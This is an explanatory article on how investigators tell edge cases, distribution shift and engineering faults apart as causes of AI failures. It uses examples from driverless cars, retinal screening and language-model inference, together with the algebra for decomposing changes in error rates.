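# Edge cases and distribution shift as root causes of AI system failures

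## What edge cases, distribution shift and root causes are

When a machine learning system fails, investigators often settle on one of two explanations. Either the system met a rare input it could not handle (an edge case), or the conditions in use differed from those it was built and tested for (a distribution shift). The two explanations require different evidence and different fixes. Either can also obscure a more ordinary cause, such as an engineering fault (an error in code, configuration, data processing or infrastructure) or a management decision to deploy a system with a known weakness. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on driverless cars, but it applies equally well to a model that reads medical scans.

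### How a model learns, and what its score leaves out

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Engineers give it examples labeled with the right answers, such as street photographs in which people have outlined every pedestrian, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the model's answers come close to the labels. The model learns what a pedestrian looks like from these examples, not from a written rule, and the examples are only a sample of what it could encounter. To test whether the model works on new examples, engineers hold back part of the sample during training and score the model on that part afterwards.

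The score relies on the assumption that the training data and the test data come from the same distribution, so the model will work under the conditions it learned in. (A distribution is, roughly, everything that might turn up, together with how often each thing does.) *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes this as the classical assumption in machine learning. Developers often extend it to the data a system will receive in service, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

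Even where the assumption holds, an average can hide a failure. Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right, a score of 99%. If 50 of the images show people at night in heavy rain, the detector could miss every one of them and still score 99%. The night-and-rain images form a slice, a subset of inputs that share a describable property, and a slice affects the average only in proportion to its size. Training also favors common inputs. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) observe in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that common situations dominate the datasets for driverless cars, so the systems end up tuned to routine situations.

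Some situations never appear in the sample. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares them to lottery prizes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably contain no grand prize, since the odds are about 1 in 292 million, yet the grand prize is the reason people play. Severe crashes are likewise rare per mile. Koopman adds that there are an extremely large number of rare situations on the road. Each is unlikely, but together they carry too much risk to ignore, a pattern that statisticians call a heavy tail.

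### The operational design domain

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which engineers design it to work. Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the safety guarantees still hold once the car has left that domain. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British Standards Institution, defines a companion term, the current operational domain, as the conditions the driving system is experiencing in real time. After a crash, an investigator can compare the two domains to see whether the car was outside its design conditions at the time.

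Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to separate three kinds of failure that look alike from the outside. In the first, a car developed for the European market fails on a Chinese sign, which is outside the domain it was claimed to handle. In the second, the car misreads a European sign that is within its domain but appears in only a handful of its training images. In the third, it misreads a European sign because the engineers chose training settings to maximize the overall score, and the model never learned the sign under those settings. The problem is then in the model, and more photographs of the sign may not fix it.

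### Edge cases and corner cases

An edge case is a rare input or situation that was possible under the conditions engineers built the system for. The European sign with few training images is an edge case, unlike the Chinese sign. A system has edge-case brittleness if it does well on ordinary inputs but fails repeatably on edge cases, and the failures can be explained without a change in conditions.

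*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, reports that writers often treat "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms. Rahmani and colleagues could find neither a unified definition nor a numerical threshold for "rare".

In older engineering usage, an edge case is an extreme value or a boundary condition, according to Koopman (2026) in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*. BSI's vocabulary has a similar definition, a single rare but plausible parameter value within a scenario. Fog that reduces visibility almost to zero would be an edge case in this sense, even on an empty, straight, dry road.

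Other situations are rare only as combinations. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer ought to expect every item on that list, and it is their meeting that may be rare. They call this a corner case, and promote it to an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination brings out some new effect in the system's behaviour. BSI has wavered over the term. In BSI's *Corner case* (2020) the combination is what has to be rare, whereas a note in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) describes a corner case as a combination of values that are rare themselves. The icy road would probably pass the first test and fail the second, at least in a cold country. (The 2023 edition is no longer in force: BSI withdrew it in March 2025, and BSI now offers a sixth version.)

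An investigator would count both the thick fog and the icy road as edge cases, provided the design domain included them. The distinction is still useful for testing. An engineer can find the fog failure by varying one condition at a time, but a system could pass separate tests for ice, low sun, traffic and pedestrians and still fail when all four occur together.

A much looser usage covers any input that makes the system fail. Houben and colleagues define a "corner case" this way, as an input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour, and argue that such inputs need not be rare. A light haze that no human driver would notice counts if it makes the perception software fail. Koopman defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data, but his usage becomes similarly broad when he adds that a driverless car which makes a mistake without an equipment defect has "by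 definition encountered an edge case".

Koopman's definition has merits as a guide for engineers. He is arguing against companies that use the phrase "edge case" to dismiss embarrassing news stories, and under his definition engineers must respond to every mistake, however unusual the situation may look to the public. But the definition doesn't help explain an accident. If an edge case is whatever the system fails on, then "the car failed because it met an edge case" means that the car failed because it met something it failed on. No evidence could count against that statement, and it rules out no other cause. Koopman also mentions training data, which an investigator could count, but he infers the shortage of data from the mistake itself, and the unlearned sign that Hodge and colleagues describe may have come from the training settings instead. Koopman concedes that some readers will object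 to his definition.

BSI's first definition of an edge case, from January 2020, required extreme or rare conditions that challenge the system's capabilities. By June, BSI had dropped the reference to the system and required only a rare value. Under the revised definition, someone can identify an edge case without knowing whether the system failed, which is necessary if edge cases are to explain failures.

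Investigators measure rarity or change against a reference distribution, such as the training data, the intended conditions of use or last year's traffic, and their choice can determine whether an event counts as rare. People in strange costumes are rare in a year of city driving but ordinary on the evening of 31 October. Koopman, Kane and Black cite Halloween because such events affect a whole fleet at once, so the failures may occur together. Under their definition, a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) similarly treats a situation as a corner case only until the relevant data is added to the training set. An investigator therefore has to judge what was rare for the version of the software that failed, not for a later one.

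One widely used definition of edge cases also covers some changed conditions. Rahmani and colleagues include "novel" situations, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on the streets. But a road user that did not exist when engineers collected the data is better described as a change in the world.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions engineers used to build or test a system and those it encounters in use. If the difference reduces performance, the system has a distribution-shift weakness. A model may still perform well under a shift, so finding a shift does not establish that the shift caused a failure.

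Houben and colleagues mention that differences in imaging protocols and in patients' anatomy can stop a medical model from working on images other than those it learned from. A clinic might use such a model to read photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, and decide which patients should see a specialist.

The clinic buys a new camera that takes darker, bluer photographs than the old one. This is an example of covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same.

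Later the clinic starts taking patients from a diabetes ward, and the share of its patients who need a specialist rises from one in fifty to one in five. Diseased and healthy eyes each look the same as before, but diseased eyes are now more common. This change in proportions is called label shift, and a model that learned to expect few cases will tend to refer too few people.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer or the outcome for a given input. Suppose the health service then lowers its threshold for referral in April. The right answer for the same photograph can change from "no referral" in March to "refer" in April. The model still gives the answers it gave before, so some of them are now wrong.

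Researchers distinguish these categories slightly differently, and not only in their formulas. Hodge and colleagues give the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, which at the clinic would be a disease the model has no label for. They also hold the inputs fixed when they define concept shift, whereas Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, let the inputs and the right answers change together. Diet and colleagues also count corner cases as examples of all three shifts, which would make edge cases and distribution shift a single cause.

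Distribution shift can be present from the start, although the word "shift" suggests a change over time. Diet and colleagues name two main sources. One is an environment that changes, whether suddenly, slowly or with the seasons. The other is selection bias, where the training sample never represented the place of use. If every photograph in the clinic's training data came from a university hospital in another city, the mismatch existed on the first day of use, and an investigator who looks only for a date when things got worse will miss the mismatch.

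Shifts can also originate inside the system. The causes of covariate shift that Hodge and colleagues list include blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. In the last example, the model's inputs change and a statistical test may well detect the change, but the cause is an engineering fault that someone can correct without changing the model.

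### Incidents and their causes

An incident, broadly, is an event in which a system caused harm or came close to it. Organisations differ on which events count. NASA (2023) defines a "mishap" as an event that causes unplanned or unexpected injury, property damage or environmental impact, and excludes the failure of a test object if the testers expected it to fail. Under that definition, it is not a mishap if a detector misses pedestrians in a test meant to break it.

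A failure can have several kinds of cause. The proximate cause is the event or error that came immediately before the harm. A contributing factor is any condition that made the failure more likely or worse, at any level from a sensor to a regulator. A root cause is a contributing factor whose removal would prevent the failure and others like it. A failure may have several root causes, though some safety researchers dispute that accidents have root causes at all.

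An accident that didn't involve AI shows these levels clearly. In 2003 the weather satellite NOAA N Prime fell to the factory floor when technicians tilted it on a cart that lacked its bolts. The missing bolts were the proximate cause. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, lists the failures behind it: the team that removed the bolts told nobody, and the lead technician and quality assurance both stamped the procedure without inspecting the cart. Supervisors also routinely allowed people to sign off work without verification. That practice is a candidate for a root cause because ending it could have prevented other accidents as well, while replacing the bolts would have saved only this satellite.

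Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. If a car using the system had struck a road worker, the missed detection would have been the proximate cause and the gap in the data a contributing factor. "Edge case" describes the failure at the level of that contributing factor. An investigation that stops there would miss the root causes: someone chose where and in what weather to collect the data, and either nobody compared the data with the places where the car would drive or nobody acted on the comparison.

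### What the label decides

How a failure is labeled guides what the operator does next. For edge-case brittleness, operators usually collect or stage more of the rare examples and train on them, but this has limits. Koopman points to a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, and Koopman, Kane and Black argue that fixing even many rare defects hardly improves safety if there is a practically endless supply of them.

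A distribution shift usually calls for retraining on current data, but the remedy depends on the kind of shift. The eye clinic's covariate shift came from a new camera, so retraining on photographs from that camera will help. After the change in the referral threshold, someone has to relabel the photographs before retraining, because the old labels would reinforce the wrong answers. If the system was used outside its design domain, as in Hodge and colleagues' example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, the immediate remedy is to restrict its use.

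If engineers misclassify a failure, their repair can leave its cause in place. Suppose a loose mounting blurs the clinic's photographs and the engineers call them edge cases. They gather several hundred blurred images and retrain the model, and its score recovers, but the mounting keeps loosening. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that a failure found in field testing counts as fixed only if the developers can show that they diagnosed its root cause correctly, which is especially hard when the fix consists of retraining a model. The fix may also introduce a new fault.

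Sometimes the organisation needs to change. If a clinic's managers bought a new camera without telling the people who maintain the model, retraining the model will fix the problem only until they buy another. A rule that managers must consult those people first would be a more lasting fix.

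## How the two kinds of failure differ, in numbers

If slices don't overlap and together cover every input, a system's overall error rate is an average weighted by their shares:

overall error = sum over slices of (share of inputs × error rate within the slice)

The overall error rate can rise because more inputs fall into slices the system handles badly, or because the system makes mistakes more often within a slice. Some algebra gives the size of each effect.

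### Splitting a change in error

P denotes the old conditions and Q the new ones. Slice i makes up a share pᵢ of the inputs under P and qᵢ under Q, and the system's error rate on it is aᵢ under P and bᵢ under Q. The overall error rate was Σ pᵢaᵢ and is now Σ qᵢbᵢ.

Now imagine a halfway point where the mix of inputs has changed but the error rates have not. Overall error there would be Σ qᵢaᵢ. The change from P to Q is the step to the halfway point plus the step onward from it:

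E(Q) − E(P) = (Σ qᵢaᵢ − Σ pᵢaᵢ) + (Σ qᵢbᵢ − Σ qᵢaᵢ)

= Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)aᵢ + Σ qᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)

The first sum, the mix term, multiplies each change in share by the old error rate. The second, the rate term, multiplies each change in error rate by the new share. Together they equal the total change exactly.

The method, called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, comes from social science. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes it as a way to explain a difference in means between two populations. Economists use it to study pay gaps, where one group may earn less because it has less education or because employers pay it less for the same education.

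### A worked example

Suppose a system fails on 1% of ordinary inputs and on 40% of a rare slice that makes up 0.1% of all inputs. Its overall error rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 1.04%. A test on 10,000 random inputs would produce about 104 errors on average, four of them from the slice. The total would vary by about ten between such tests by chance alone, so the overall score is nearly useless for finding the weakness.

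Then either the slice grows to 5% of inputs while every error rate stays the same, or the slice stays rare and the error rate on ordinary inputs rises from 1% to 3%. An operator who watches only the overall error rate sees it roughly triple in both cases.

| Conditions | Rare slice's share | Error on ordinary inputs | Error on rare slice | Overall error | Mix term (points) | Rate term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
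| Old conditions | 0.1% | 1% | 40% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Rare slice grows | 5% | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | +1.91 | 0 |
| Ordinary error rises | 0.1% | 3% | 40% | 3.04% | 0 | +2.00 |
| Both | 5% | 3% | 40% | 4.85% | +1.91 | +1.90 |

An investigator could probably tell the two cases apart by reading a few dozen randomly chosen failures. If the slice has grown, it accounts for 20,000 of the 29,500 errors in every million inputs, or about two in three. If ordinary error has risen, the slice accounts for 400 of 30,370, or about one in 76.

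The same repair also affects the two kinds of failure very differently. Suppose engineers collect more examples of the rare slice and retrain until the system fails on only 1% of it. If the slice had grown, overall error falls from 2.95% to 1%. If ordinary error had risen, overall error falls only from 3.04% to 3.00%, because the engineers spent their budget on a slice that contributed little to it.

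When the slice grows, edge-case brittleness and distribution shift both contribute to the extra errors. The 40% error rate was there from the start, and the growth of the slice is a shift. With only two slices, the mix term is the change in share times the gap between the two error rates, here 4.9 points × 39%, or 1.91 points. If either factor is zero, so is the term, which is why the overall error rate doesn't rise when the shift is toward inputs the system handles well, or when the inputs it handles badly stay rare. Removing either cause would have prevented the extra errors, so it makes little sense to attribute them to only one.

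The failure rate in the rare slice did not change, but the system was already failing there 400 times per million inputs under the old conditions. The decomposition leaves out those failures because it measures only changes, so an investigator looking for edge-case brittleness must also check the error rate in each slice.

### When the mix and the error rates both change

The two terms in the last row of the table are nearly equal, but the split depends on the order of the calculation, which changed the mix first, at the old error rates. An analyst could equally change the error rates first, at the old shares, and would then get 2.00 points for the rates and 1.81 for the mix. The total is 3.81 points in either order.

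The discrepancy of about 0.1 points is an interaction between the two changes. The extra errors on ordinary inputs matter slightly less when there are fewer ordinary inputs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies a Kitagawa decomposition to changes in jobs' exposure to AI, reports the interaction as a third component. This avoids choosing which change to count first, but leaves a component that belongs to neither cause.

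The choice between old and new error rates hardly matters in this example, but it can reverse the conclusion in others. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night, and 10% of driving is at night. The company then fits a camera that works better in the dark but suffers from glare, so the detector misses 5% by day and 3% at night. Meanwhile, night driving rises to 30% of the total. The overall error rate goes from 2.4% to 4.4%. At the old error rates, the extra night driving added 0.8 percentage points, because the detector missed more pedestrians at night than by day. At the new rates it removed 0.4 points, since the detector now does better at night. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether the extra night driving raised or lowered the overall error rate, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

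Such reversals occur in real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a part due to how that condition related to death. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. The difference in condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap when calculated with the relationship estimated for women, but −0.7 points with the relationship estimated for men, as if the men had arrived slightly healthier.

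This example is weaker than it looks, since neither the −0.7 nor the total gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the data, and at least one component changed sign in 27 of them with a simple linear model (only two were significant at the 5% level) and in 76 with a large pretrained one (only 19 were). They also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data, so a larger sample doesn't necessarily help.

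Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both directions and not to average them, because averaging a positive and a negative number conceals the disagreement. A disagreement in sign is useful to an investigator because it means that the slices that used to be hard are no longer the hard ones, and somebody should find out why.

The algebra doesn't identify the cause either. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) compares how different fields interpret the same two terms. The biologist Ronald Fisher, studying natural selection, treated the first term as the cause of interest and the second as a remainder reflecting a changed context. Economists often care most about the second, because it may contain hidden discrimination. An AI company might prefer to blame the mix because it seems outside the company's control, but the company's choice of where to deploy a system also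 changes the mix.

### What a higher error rate within a slice means

The mix term corresponds to covariate shift and the rate term to concept shift only if the slices are fine enough. Suppose the analyst in the worked example has no label for the rare slice and puts all inputs into one group. That group's share is 100% before and after, so the mix term must be zero. The whole rise from 1.04% to 2.95% is then counted in the rate term, and a change in the inputs looks like a decline in the model.

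The eye clinic's new camera would mislead an analyst in a similar way. If the slices are age groups, each group keeps the same share but has a higher error rate, even though the right answer for each photograph hasn't changed. A faulty software update could produce the same pattern. An investigator can therefore use a large rate term to decide where to look next, but concept shift is only one of the explanations to check.

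Finer slices create a different problem because some will contain inputs that never occurred under the old conditions, which leaves no old error rate to put into the formula. For example, if a European sign detector was never shown a Chinese sign last year, we don't know how often it would have misread one.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing error rates only on inputs that are reasonably common under both sets of conditions. Their example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They construct a shared population that gives weight to a kind of person only if both states have enough such people, and then divide the drop into three parts, each with its own remedy:

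- Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found difficult in West Virginia. Engineers can then reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland.
- People with the same characteristics may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland. Engineers may then need new labels from Maryland, or additional facts about each person that explain the difference.
- Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia and whom the model predicts badly. A survey aimed at those groups would supply the missing examples.

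The first and third parts together correspond to the mix term. Each kind of person has a weight in the shared population proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the shares in the two states, so the smaller share largely determines the weight. The slice that grew from 0.1% to 5% makes up about 0.2% of the shared population, so 1.87 of the 1.91 points in the mix term fall in the third part, and the remedy is to collect more examples of the slice. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. Their method also estimates the terms from samples, which adds uncertainty that these examples omit because they use exact shares.

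### Rare events in small samples and large fleets

After a failure, investigators often search the training data for similar situations. Finding none is only weak evidence that the world has changed, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is absent from 10,000 random samples with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

The effect is larger when there are many rare situations. Suppose a road network has 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per image. About 368 of them will be missing from a training set of 10,000 images. In use, roughly one image in 27 will show a situation the model never trained on, even though nothing about the road has changed. Real datasets probably have worse gaps, because their images are not independent draws (for example, 10,000 video frames from one afternoon contain only that afternoon's weather).

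Small tests have the same weakness. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions a day. Even if the test queries come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the test can miss failures that will appear in use. If query i produces a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n queries is

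1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. The chance of at least one failure rises to 63% over a million queries, and a failure is almost certain over ten million.

A few queries account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the answer it gave was harmless. They transformed these probabilities into scores and fitted a straight line to the ten highest, which let them estimate how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. In one set of experiments, on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time,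 and it was too low in 34% of cases. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case. A model wrote the queries, so the results don't establish how well the method would work on requests from real users. The method also assumes no distribution shift, so it can't predict what happens if people start asking different questions.

A growing fleet of driverless cars meets rare events more often because it drives more miles. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the company's driving at 50 million autonomous miles a quarter. If an event happens once in ten million miles on average, a fleet that drives five million miles a quarter has about a 61% chance of getting through a quarter without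 one. A fleet that drives 50 million will have about five a quarter. The rate per mile is the same in both cases, though the increase may look like a new problem to the public.

Before calling a run of incidents a shift, an investigator should divide by exposure, and the choice of denominator matters. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, Waymo's busiest month in California. It also reports that nearly half of the miles are driven without a passenger. If empty miles grow faster than rides, incidents per ride will rise even when incidents per mile don't.

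A constant overall rate per mile doesn't rule out a shift either. Liberal.gr lists ten cities, seven of which Waymo added within a year, including Atlanta, Miami and Houston, so the fleet grew while its surroundings changed. An investigator would need the rate per mile in each city, or better, in each kind of situation, to separate the effect of growth from the effect of new surroundings.

### Rare or shifted against which baseline

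Using P and Q requires someone to choose what counts as the old conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for software that flags unfamiliar inputs, defines "out-of-distribution" only relative to a stated reference distribution. Data counts as out-of-distribution if it is extremely improbable under that reference.

Suppose a driverless car crashes in snow in January. Engineers collected its training data in summer, so the data contains no snow. The car's operational design domain includes snow and covers a dozen cities, most of them warm. Across all of them, snow falls during about one hour in 500 over the year. In the city where the car crashed, it snowed during one hour in ten the previous January. The snow was therefore a distribution shift relative to the training data, an edge case relative to a year's driving across the whole design domain, and ordinary weather relative to the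 previous January in the same city.

Comparing the car's driving conditions with the training data shows whether the model had a chance to learn about snow. Comparing them with the design domain shows whether the company claimed the car could handle snow, and comparing them with last January's driving shows whether something changed recently. Investigators who report "distribution shift" without naming the baseline could be describing a sudden change in the weather or a gap that the company left in its data from the start.

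The distinction also applies to Hodge and colleagues' traffic signs. They classify the rare European sign as out-of-distribution for the model but inside the design domain. They add that for a car designed to drive anywhere, the design domain is the whole world. Even the Chinese sign would then be inside the domain, and the car's maker could no longer blame a failure on the car being outside it.

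The choice of test set can determine whether rare classes count as a distribution shift. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes generalization error, which occurs when training and test data come from the same distribution, from distributional error, the extra error that appears when they don't. It lists class imbalance as one influence on generalization error, but treats a training set with many rare classes, paired with a test set in which all classes are equally common, as a special case of label shift.

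Suppose a detector recognizes 20 types of sign. It fails on 40% of the images of one type, which makes up 0.1% of the training images, and on 1% of the rest. Its error is 1.04% on a test set with the same proportions and 2.95% on a balanced test set, where each type makes up 5% of the images. These figures match those in the worked example, but here the error is higher because the test's designers included a larger share of the rare type, not because the roads or the model changed.

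A baseline also can't establish that an unfamiliar input caused a failure. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) observes that, in the usual setup, whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the task and the training data, not on the model. If two driving models are trained on the same summer images, snow is unfamiliar to both, but one of them may still drive well in it.

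### Corner cases as low-density data

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) proposes a definition that would remove much of this distinction. It defines a corner case as a new input x, with label y, whose probability under the observed training data is close to zero, or P(x, y) ≈ 0. The probability density at a point is roughly how closely packed the training examples are around it, so corner cases lie where training examples are sparse.

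The proposal describes two main types of corner case. A semantic corner case contains an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar scene, such as a bear on a city street. A covariate corner case changes the whole image, for example through fog, nightfall or a move to a different country. The second type covers much of what other researchers call distribution shift, as well as camera faults such as dead pixels. Edge cases, shifts and engineering faults can therefore all fall into the same category.

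A definition based on density avoids relying on lists of examples, as earlier definitions did. Those examples sometimes contradicted the way cars are used. One scheme classified a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sold automated driving systems that worked only in traffic jams. A density-based definition also avoids the circularity in Koopman's, because it doesn't depend on whether the system failed.

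The experiments give the proposal some support. Schmidt and colleagues trained segmentation models, which label each pixel of an image, on street scenes in clear weather and then added artificial fog. A detector based on density ranked a foggy image as more unusual than a clear one 68% of the time in the lightest fog and 98.5% of the time in the thickest, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also did worse as the fog thickened, with one falling from 75.8 to 68.5 on a standard measure of how well predicted regions match the true ones. Low density and poor performance went together, but the evidence comes from only three levels of synthetic fog. On two other datasets, chosen to represent a major and a minor change of surroundings, the detector scored 99.8% and 99.9%. It distinguished both from the training data, but its scores didn't show which change was larger.

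*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a general argument against relying on a single score of this kind. It tests several existing detectors with a set of small photographs as the familiar data. The detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, and their accuracy dropped markedly when they had to name the kind.

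Jaziri and colleagues also prove that the problem goes beyond defects in the current software. If many different inputs can receive the same score, some different distributions of inputs will always produce identical patterns of scores, and no test that uses only the score can tell them apart. Telling them apart matters because they can call for different responses. An operator might clean up a noisy image, discard a corrupted one, or retrain the model on a new kind of object. The researchers propose measuring several properties of each image instead of one.

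Several measurements would help an investigator distinguish fog from a bear, but to tell whether a failure is an edge case or a shift, the investigator also needs to know how often the input occurs in use. In the worked example, the rare slice makes up 0.1% of the training data whether it later stays at 0.1% of the inputs or grows to 5%, so its density under the training data is the same in both cases. The definition includes P but not Q, so it doesn't account for the growth that nearly tripled the error rate.

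The repairs also differ because engineers may need a special search to find examples of an edge case. To collect 1,000 examples of a slice that makes up 0.1% of inputs, they have to record about a million inputs or stage the situation themselves. If a shift raises the slice to 5%, they need about 20,000 inputs and can get the missing data from ordinary recent traffic.

Concept shift is also hard to classify. After the eye clinic's referral threshold changes, a typical-looking photograph can be labelled "refer". Such photographs and that label are each common in the training data, but they rarely occur together. This is a corner case under the general definition, since P(x, y) is close to zero, but it matches neither of the two main types. A detector that examines only the photograph would not flag it.

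The low-density definition suits a monitor in a moving car, because the car may need to slow down for anything unfamiliar, whatever the reason. An investigator, who has more time and a different task, needs both a measure of how unusual an input was and dated records of what the system received.

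## Securing the evidence and ruling out engineering faults

Investigators should rule out engineering faults before they test for an edge case or a distribution shift. They first need to preserve the evidence and build a timeline. Then they can replay the inputs that caused the failure on both the version that failed and an earlier one.

### Preserving the evidence

Evidence can disappear quickly, sometimes because of the repair. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs language models and other AI models. In 75 of them engineers took no action beyond monitoring, an option they used when a problem was brief or cleared up by itself. In another 14 they restarted machines, which can erase the state that produced the failure. If a system is still causing harm, the operator has to stop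 it first, but someone should save the following before restarting it:

- the raw input, such as the original photograph, and the processed version that the model received
- the output, any error codes and the action that followed
- the exact model file, or a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does)
- the configuration, including thresholds, standing instructions to the model, the type of chip and the number format
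- the contents and date of any database that the system consulted
- earlier messages and other stored state from the same session
- every human intervention, such as an override, a retry, a restart or a rollback, with its time

Investigators need both the raw and the processed input because a replay from the processed input skips preprocessing and would miss a fault there. They need a record of any interventions because a log may contain only the corrected result. If a nurse at the eye clinic overrides a referral, the patient's record may show the nurse's decision but not the model's.

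A product name is not enough to identify a model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind the same name without telling customers. A customer who can't get the model file can run a fixed set of test prompts every day and keep the dated answers, which at least helps show when the behaviour changed.

### Building a timeline

A timeline should include every change that could affect the output, including changes to routing rules, data feeds, default settings and software libraries as well as new models. It should also show when failures occurred and which users, servers and products they affected.

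Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from spring 2026 in which this mattered. Anthropic makes the Claude language models, and users of its programming tool, Claude Code, had complained that the tool was getting worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering.
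- On 26 March it released code meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A timeline can separate them, because complaints about each change should start and stop at particular times and come from particular users. The second bug should affect only people who had left a session idle. That failure was an engineering fault, although Anthropic calls the idle sessions a "corner case". The trigger was unusual, but the model was working with its own reasoning missing.

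Timing alone can mislead when a company makes many changes a week. An investigator should treat a change made just before the failures as a possible cause, then test it by replay.

### Replaying the failure on the same version

In a replay, the investigator runs the preserved inputs through the same model, code and configuration. If the failure recurs every time, a temporary hardware fault probably didn't cause it. The cause may still be a preprocessing bug rather than an edge case, since the bug would recur just as reliably. If the failure doesn't recur, either it is intermittent or the replay lacks something that was present the first time.

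Intermittent failures are common with language models. A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when engineers set it to choose the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at every step, a setting called greedy decoding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. That order depends partly on how many requests a server processes together, called the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies changes in batch size as the largest source of variation. The chips themselves can be consistent. In a test from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a chip repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times and gets the same result each time.

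These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and one different token can change everything that follows. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these combinations. When they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation on those problems disappeared.

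The number format can change a model's output even on identical hardware. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two common 16-bit formats and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the test. Repeated runs within one format matched exactly. On a programming test, one model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26% of problems, but running its programs gave the same outcome for 98%. Investigators should therefore compare outcomes rather than exact wording, although outcomes can also change. On a mathematics test, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong.

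An intermittent fault may not appear in a few replays, just as a rare input may not appear in a small test. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, there is about a 45% chance that it won't appear in 100 replays, and you need 373 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The replay should use the build that customers had. Anthropic struggled to reproduce the deleted-reasoning bug partly because of an experiment that ran only on its internal servers. A separate display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

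### Replaying the inputs on an earlier version

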